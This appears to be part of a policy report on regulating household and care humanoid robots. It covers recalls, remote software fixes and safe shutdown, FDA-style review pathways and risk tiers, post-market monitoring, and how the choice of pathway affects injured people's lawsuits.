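Once the regulator has found a fault, someone has to fix or remove the robots. With medical devices, the maker nearly always decides whether to do so. GAO found that makers had identified the problem in 96 percent of the 3,934 device recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. FDA formally requested one recall and ordered none. It has ordered recalls only four times since Congress gave it the power in 1990, for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfectant.

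The power to order a recall can have an effect even when FDA doesn't use it, because a maker may act sooner if it knows that an order could follow. But there have also been long delays that an order might have shortened. After FDA discovered that a warming blanket had burned patients, it sent the maker a warning letter in March 2024, and the recall began nine months later. In the one case where FDA formally requested a recall, it sent a warning letter in November 2022 but didn't make the request until August 2023.

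FDA can recommend changes to a maker's recall plan, such as whom to notify, but officials told GAO that they can't require the maker to adopt them. To order a recall, FDA must first tell the maker to stop distributing the device and to warn users, and then offer a hearing. A robot regulator should be able to act faster when the danger is serious. It could order a two-week pause of one function, such as carrying hot liquids, and hold the hearing during the pause.

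Closing a recall takes even longer. FDA aims to close each one within three months of the maker saying it has finished, but GAO found that 74 percent of closures took longer, even when it counted three months as 90 working days, which is more than four calendar months. The most serious recalls took an average of 263 working days, or about a year. Throughout that time, FDA had not confirmed the makers' claims that the work was done, though patients were not necessarily using faulty devices. Officials said they often skipped reviewing makers' progress reports and visiting sites because they had too few staff. A federal hiring freeze in 2025 then stopped them from filling three new posts.

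A recall can also fail to solve the problem. The maker of the silicone breathing tube recalled in 2022 issued revised instructions in January 2024, and in July it told customers to stop using the tube. By then it had received 77 complaints, some involving brain injury or death. A robot regulator should keep counting injuries and near misses after a repair and not close the recall until their rate has fallen.

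When a robot's maker is foreign, the regulator may have nobody within reach to carry out a recall. An online marketplace could do it instead. In November 2026, a federal court dismissed Amazon's challenge to the CPSC over the company's responsibility for recalling products that other firms sell through its warehouses. A robot law could explicitly require whoever imports or delivers a robot to recall it if the maker won't.

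### Remote repairs and shutdown

Many faulty robots could be repaired without leaving the home. The 10,000 robots in the example run for a combined 40,000 hours a day, so the dangerous update causes one extra injury about every 25 days. If the recall took nine months to begin, as with the warming blanket, about 11 more people would get hurt. A software repair could reach most of the robots in a day, and the maker would know which ones had installed it, whereas with a mailed recall notice the maker has to check whether customers opened the letter.

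NHTSA treats remote fixes for safety defects in cars as part of the recall system. Robot law should treat such fixes the same way and require a public notice for each one. The notice should describe what the robot did wrong, because owners may need to check whether it has already damaged a gas pipe or put medicines in the wrong place.

Restoring the previous software version is often the quickest repair, and it is safer than writing new code in a hurry because the old version already has a record in use. But the maker must keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs, because the update could otherwise destroy evidence that an injured person needs.

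A remote shutdown is more drastic, and a careless one could cause the injury it was meant to prevent. A walking humanoid that loses power may fall on someone, and one that freezes while lifting an elderly man out of the bath may leave him stuck partway. The command should therefore make the robot finish or abandon its task safely, put down what it is holding, sit and then lock its motors. Someone in the room should still be able to cut the power immediately, because the thrashing H1 stopped only when its power went off. If a person depends on the robot to get out of bed, the regulator should consider that disabling one risky function is usually better than disabling the whole machine, and a full shutdown should come with a human carer or a replacement robot.

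Robots without an internet connection won't receive the command. If 3 percent of the 10,000 were offline, 300 would still have the fault. The maker could program robots to stop working after a week without contact, but a long network failure would also disable robots without the fault. A reasonable compromise would be to block only the most dangerous tasks after a week offline and to contact the owners by letter and phone.

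The remote channel is also a target for attackers, because anyone who took control of it could send harmful instructions to every connected robot at once. Each robot should accept only updates that carry the maker's cryptographic signature, and at least two people should have to approve each release. Letting a regulator shut down robots directly would give attackers a second way in. It would be safer for the regulator to issue a legal order requiring the maker to act within hours.

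This arrangement works only if the maker still exists and is allowed to send updates. A start-up might go bankrupt and leave thousands of robots with a known fault. The regulator could require makers to deposit their software and signing keys with an independent custodian, and to pay in advance for a few years of emergency repairs. In the United States, the FCC may stop permitting updates to older foreign-produced robots after 1 January 2029. Unless the agency extends its permission or exempts safety repairs, a security rule could prevent makers from fixing robots that are injuring people.

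## Choosing a review pathway for a particular robot

Suppose a company wants to sell a humanoid robot, with the same body and learned model, for three jobs: moving boxes behind a warehouse fence, doing chores in a family home, and lifting a frail person out of bed. Each job puts different people at risk, so a regulator could reasonably choose a different one of the five main review pathways for each.

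| Pathway | What the maker must do | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Test the robot against a standard, keep a technical file and declare that it complies | Familiar faults that the standard has a test for, such as an overheating battery | Little money or time, but nobody outside the company checks the robot before sale |
| Independent certification | Submit the robot and its file to an outside body | Careless testing, and faults in conventional safety parts | Laboratory fees and a wait; it adds little where no test method exists |
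| First-of-a-kind classification with special controls | List the risks, propose a control for each and show that the controls work | Known hazards of a new type of machine, including in later competitors' products | For devices, a $191,020 fee, often eight months or more, and about an even chance of success |
| Full approval | Show in trials that the robot is safe and effective for a stated use, and pass a factory inspection | Common faults that appear only with real users, and poor manufacturing | For devices, a $636,732 fee, the trials, and a review that recently averaged about 20 months |
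| Time-limited or staged permission | Sell a few robots, report on them, and earn the right to sell more | Faults frequent enough to show up in a small group | Slower sales, and some risk to the first users |

The fees are a small part of the cost. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that the main expense in this kind of regulation is the experiments a company has to run before the agency makes a decision.

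A regulator could combine staged permission with any of the other pathways. In *AI Algorithms Need FDA-Style Drug Trials*, Groth, Nitzberg and Russell suggested that algorithms be tested in simulations and then with a small group of users before reaching the whole market. Lee and colleagues proposed AI device clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Normally the regulator must build a case for taking a product off the market, but under this proposal the maker must produce evidence to keep selling it. Such a rule would have given the maker of the ReWalk exoskeleton, which missed its deadline for starting a safety study, a much stronger reason to start on time.

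The law would also have to settle what happens to robots already in people's homes when a permission lapses. As with a recall, locking the riskiest tasks would usually be better than switching every robot off.

### FDA's risk grid

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, FDA sketched a grid for sorting software functions by risk. One axis is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring list its four levels:

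1. information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart trouble
2. information that does, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
3. action under a health professional's supervision
4. fully autonomous action

The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both cases. Software that only provides information can also be high-risk. Innolitics places advice on adjusting insulin high on the grid and notes that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make it less directive.

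The first axis is much less useful for sorting robots, because a machine that picks things up is already acting. A humanoid that works alone is at level four whether it is folding towels or carrying boiling water, so robots have to be sorted almost entirely by the consequences axis.

A regulator should count supervision as a safeguard only if the supervisor could prevent the injury in time. A doctor can take a minute to check a prescription, but a robot's supervisor may have much less time. A person who slips from half a metre up reaches the floor in about a third of a second. The humanoid that Siemens researchers tested could take three times as long to stop, and stopping wouldn't break the person's fall.

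Covington points out that FDA didn't say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to device Classes I to III. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid to decide what evidence a maker needs, but not to choose the pathway, which existing law already governs. It also warns that sharp lines between categories encourage companies to design products to fit a category instead of addressing the risk. The Chamber represents device makers, but the warning is fair. If lifting people required full approval, a robot maker might call the same movement "steadying". A rule based on how much of a person's weight the robot carries would be harder to evade.

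The legal objection matters less for robots, since Congress would be writing a new law and could let the grid determine the pathway.

### Ingold's four tiers

Ingold sorts whole machines by what their bodies can do and how autonomous they are. Tier 1, low risk, covers stationary assistants such as smart speakers. Tier 2, moderate risk, covers mobile robots that don't handle objects with limbs, such as vacuum and delivery robots. Tier 3, high risk, covers mobile robots with autonomous arms or hands. Tier 4, the highest risk, covers humanoids used in elder care, child care and medical care.

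The table places the example humanoid in both systems.

| Job | FDA's grid | Ingold's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes behind a fence | Fully autonomous, with limited consequences while the fence keeps people out | Tier 3 |
| Chores in a family home | Fully autonomous, with consequences from limited (towels) to severe (boiling water) | Tier 3, or Tier 4 if it looks after a child or an elderly relative |
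| Lifting a frail person | Severe consequences; one level less independent if a health professional supervises | Tier 4, supervised or not |

The tiers and the grid differ most on the warehouse humanoid. It is in Tier 3 because it has autonomous arms, although Ingold's example for that tier is a home robot. On the grid, its risk is lower because the fence keeps people away, so a dropped box hurts nobody. The lower rating seems better, but only while the fence keeps people out. A technician who goes in to free a jammed box is exposed to the same arms as a family would be, so the rating depends on a system that reliably stops the robot before anyone enters.

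The grid is hard to apply in the home because it classifies functions, and the humanoid could occupy dozens of positions on it in one afternoon as its owner gives it brief instructions. Ingold instead assigns each machine to a single tier, which is far easier to enforce. A regulator could combine the two approaches by rating each robot according to the most dangerous thing it can do, and lowering the rating only for tasks that the maker has reliably locked.

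Both systems give lifting people a high rating, but Ingold's depends too much on the robot's shape. A two-armed robot on wheels isn't a humanoid in the usual sense, so it would arguably be in Tier 3 even while lifting the same patient. A self-driving, armless motorised hoist could be in Tier 2. Yet a humanoid that only delivered newspapers in a care home would be in Tier 4. Ingold admits that some of the lines will feel arbitrary at the margins. Defining Tier 4 by the task would make them less arbitrary.

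### The case for an FDA-like regulator

A common argument for prior approval is that learned models fail in ways that even their developers can't explain. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) gives the example of Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. IBM's engineers could suggest several reasons but didn't know which was right. If the developer can't explain a failure, an injured person will struggle to prove in court what went wrong.

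Tutt argued that criminal law and injury lawsuits would not adequately control such systems, and that a federal agency should approve the most complex and dangerous algorithms before sale. Approval would require evidence that the algorithms were safe and effective for their intended use and that the maker had done enough to prevent harmful misuse. Tutt considered most algorithms harmless enough to leave unregulated.

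Tutt also wanted to regulate algorithms, not robots as such. But a review of the model alone would miss hazards that depend on the robot's body. The same model could run a wheeled robot that stays upright without power and a humanoid that might fall on someone if it lost power.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) concludes that FDA-style review works best on a finished application with a particular use, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. For robots, this favours reviewing the complete machine in a stated setting.

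The institute argues for acting before sale mainly because a company that needs permission has a strong reason to cooperate, and the regulator's influence drops sharply once the product is on the market. FDA's record with medical devices supports this, since the agency has hardly ever ordered a recall. The institute also wants regulators to demand evidence of benefits as well as safety. A home robot that occasionally breaks a finger isn't worth the risk if watching it takes longer than doing the chores.

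Finally, the institute distinguishes the people who buy an AI system from the people it is used on, who often have less power. A care home might buy the humanoid to save on staff, but the residents would be the people the robot lifts.

### How well the comparison with FDA fits

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse, and they set out what it has needed to work for drugs and devices. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company behind it, measure the risks, and see that testing and development are taking place. A manageable number of companies also helps, as do professions such as medicine that uphold their own standards.

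They doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions. It is hard to say where such a model begins and ends as a product, many organisations contribute to it, and some of its possible harms are too poorly understood for anyone to assign them a probability.

A humanoid is better suited to premarket review in some ways. It is a physical object with a serial number, a company can't easily ship thousands of humanoids in secret, and a laboratory can measure how hard its arm hits a dummy. Its learned model is less suited to review because monthly updates make it unclear exactly what the regulator approved, its possible mistakes can't all be listed, and a maker could run hundreds of simulations in private and submit only the best results.

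Unlike home robots, medical devices also face scrutiny from doctors, who can decline to use a device they distrust, and from insurers, who can refuse to pay for it. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) proposes building on this scrutiny by making developers disclose how their medical algorithms work, so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate them alongside FDA. A warehouse operator or a home insurer could perhaps evaluate robots in a similar way, but a family choosing a humanoid in a shop could not.

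### Standards and liability in place of approval

Opponents of prior approval worry most that useful products will arrive late or never. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, call licensing and similar proposals for AI a "regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". According to Carpenter and Ezell, Thierer's alternatives include self-regulation, duties of care and injury lawsuits. In 2014, the legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission that would mainly give other agencies expert advice instead of licensing machines.

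The device record gives this position some support, because Rogers found that serious harms didn't generally rise after FDA deregulated established device types. Standards can also be more specific than a general duty to be safe, and engineers can revise them without waiting for Congress. But the approach is weakest for a new machine, for which nobody has written the right tests yet and whose maker may be a start-up unable to pay for the injuries it causes.

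Carpenter and Ezell sensibly point out that nobody has to choose between approval, standards and liability, which already exist side by side in many industries.

Much of the recent argument is about AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approving frontier AI models, the most capable ones, on the basis of experiments that demonstrate safety. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that a White House executive order on frontier AI had in practice created something like an FDA for models, in which "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

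Ingold's proposal would have US regulators assess robots before sale and authorise plans for later updates, and China's nine proposed standards would set mandatory requirements for humanoids. A law on AI models can't replace either, because approving a model wouldn't show whether a robot crushes fingers. Cato's complaint is still a useful warning for a robot regulator, which should publish its tests and pass marks before the first application arrives.

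### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

In its discussion paper, FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale if the maker monitors the device more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring list three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for a decline in performance.

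Innolitics strongly favours the trade. A premarket study covers one version of a product and one group of users, months before launch, and a start-up has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring covers whatever version people are using. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the issue, but its point about versions applies well to a robot with monthly updates.

The objection is that the first users and anyone near them bear the risk. Lee and colleagues found that recalls of AI devices tend to come early, but 108 of the 182 recalls in their study were still unresolved when it ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

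The harm to early users depends heavily on how many there are. Suppose a humanoid has a fault that injures someone once in every 10,000 hours near people, and each robot spends two hours a day near people. If the maker sells 10,000 robots at once, they will injure about two people a day, or about 60 if the regulator takes a month to notice and stop them. If the maker may sell only 100 at first, those robots will injure about three people in 150 days, with a 95 percent chance of at least one injury in that time. The smaller release could let the regulator discover the fault after about a twentieth as many injuries, but it would delay wider sales by five months.

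As with the first release of an update, a rarer fault would probably not appear in a group this small, so monitoring would have to continue as sales grew.

If a laboratory could have found a fault with a dummy, even three injuries are too many. Monitoring after sale shouldn't replace tests of collision force, falls or pinching, because those tests can be done without hurting anyone. It is a better substitute for evidence that is hard to collect in advance, such as how well the robot works in unfamiliar kitchens or how its joints wear over three years. Earlier FDA guidance made a similar distinction. Lenz says it allowed for data collected after sale where questions about a device's effectiveness remained, though in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in place of evidence collected before sale.

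FDA is already trying a version of it in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be and that it is often unclear who is responsible for keeping an AI tool working well.

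Lenz thinks some of FDA's monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and Healthcare Dive reports that industry groups oppose universal monitoring requirements for AI devices. A robot regulator that relaxed premarket review before it had monitoring powers could therefore end up with less evidence both before and after robots go on sale.

### How the pathway affects injured people's lawsuits

US device law bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. This bar, called pre-emption, can block a lawsuit, because a jury that awards damages for a bad design is in effect requiring a different one. Whether it does depends largely on how the device reached the market.

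In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker, which FDA had cleared through 510(k), failed and she needed emergency surgery. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead, largely because FDA had asked whether the device was equivalent to an older one and had not required any particular design. The Court noted that FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

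*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter with premarket approval that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that patients couldn't sue on the grounds that the device's design or label should have been safer, since FDA had approved both and the maker couldn't freely change them. Patients can still sue over an approved device if the maker broke FDA requirements.

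A serious argument supported the Court's reasoning. A jury sees the person a product injured but not the many others it helped, so it may demand a design that leaves patients worse off overall.

First-of-a-kind classification falls between the two cases. Special controls are specific federal requirements, so they could block a claim that conflicts with them. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim over the warning on a box of tampons because FDA had prescribed what the warning should cover.

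Under a robot law that copied these rules, the review pathway would affect what a family could claim if a humanoid's grip weakened with heat and it dropped a hot pan on their child. If the regulator had only cleared the robot, the family could argue that it needed a better hand. If the regulator had fully approved it, they would have to show that the robot differed from the approved application, for example because its fingers had a cheaper coating, which is difficult to show without the factory's records. The stricter review might prevent more accidents, but it would leave people who were still injured with less legal recourse.

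Congress doesn't have to copy that result. The device rule applies to a humanoid only if the robot is a medical device, as one sold for lifting patients might be. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, by contrast, complying with a federal safety rule doesn't relieve a company of liability under state common law.

Under Ingold's proposed compromise, a maker that followed the safety framework for its tier would be liable only for negligence, so an injured person would have to prove that it had failed to take reasonable care. A maker that didn't comply would face strict liability, meaning it would be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. This rewards compliance while still letting injured people sue, but it would be fair only if they could get the robot's logs, which they would need to prove negligence.

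### A pathway for each of the three jobs

For the fenced warehouse, independent certification of the fence, sensors and stop system would probably be enough, with self-declaration for the rest of the robot. Established methods can assess most of this safety equipment, and the people nearby are trained workers. The certificate should cover only the fenced installation, so that an operator who removes the fence needs a new certificate.

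First-of-a-kind classification with staged permission seems the best fit for home robots. Full approval would require a trial of whatever owners might ask for, using a model that would be out of date by the time the robot went on sale. Self-declaration would leave visitors and small children relying on the maker's own assurance of safety. The regulator could start with a few hundred robots and low-consequence tasks such as laundry, block tasks involving hot liquids or medicines, and then allow those one at a time as evidence came in.

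A robot should need full approval before it lifts frail people, because an error could be fatal and the task is narrow enough for a proper trial against a mechanical hoist or a human carer. The approval should cover only that task, and the law should preserve injured people's right to sue.

If the same machine goes through different pathways, however, the home version would be cheaper and go on sale sooner, and a family that couldn't afford the version approved for lifting people might ask it to lift a grandmother out of bed. The regulator should test whether the lock that prevents this holds when someone begs or says it's an emergency. It should also require the maker to count how often owners ask the robot to lift someone, because frequent attempts would show that people were already relying on it for a job it wasn't approved to do.
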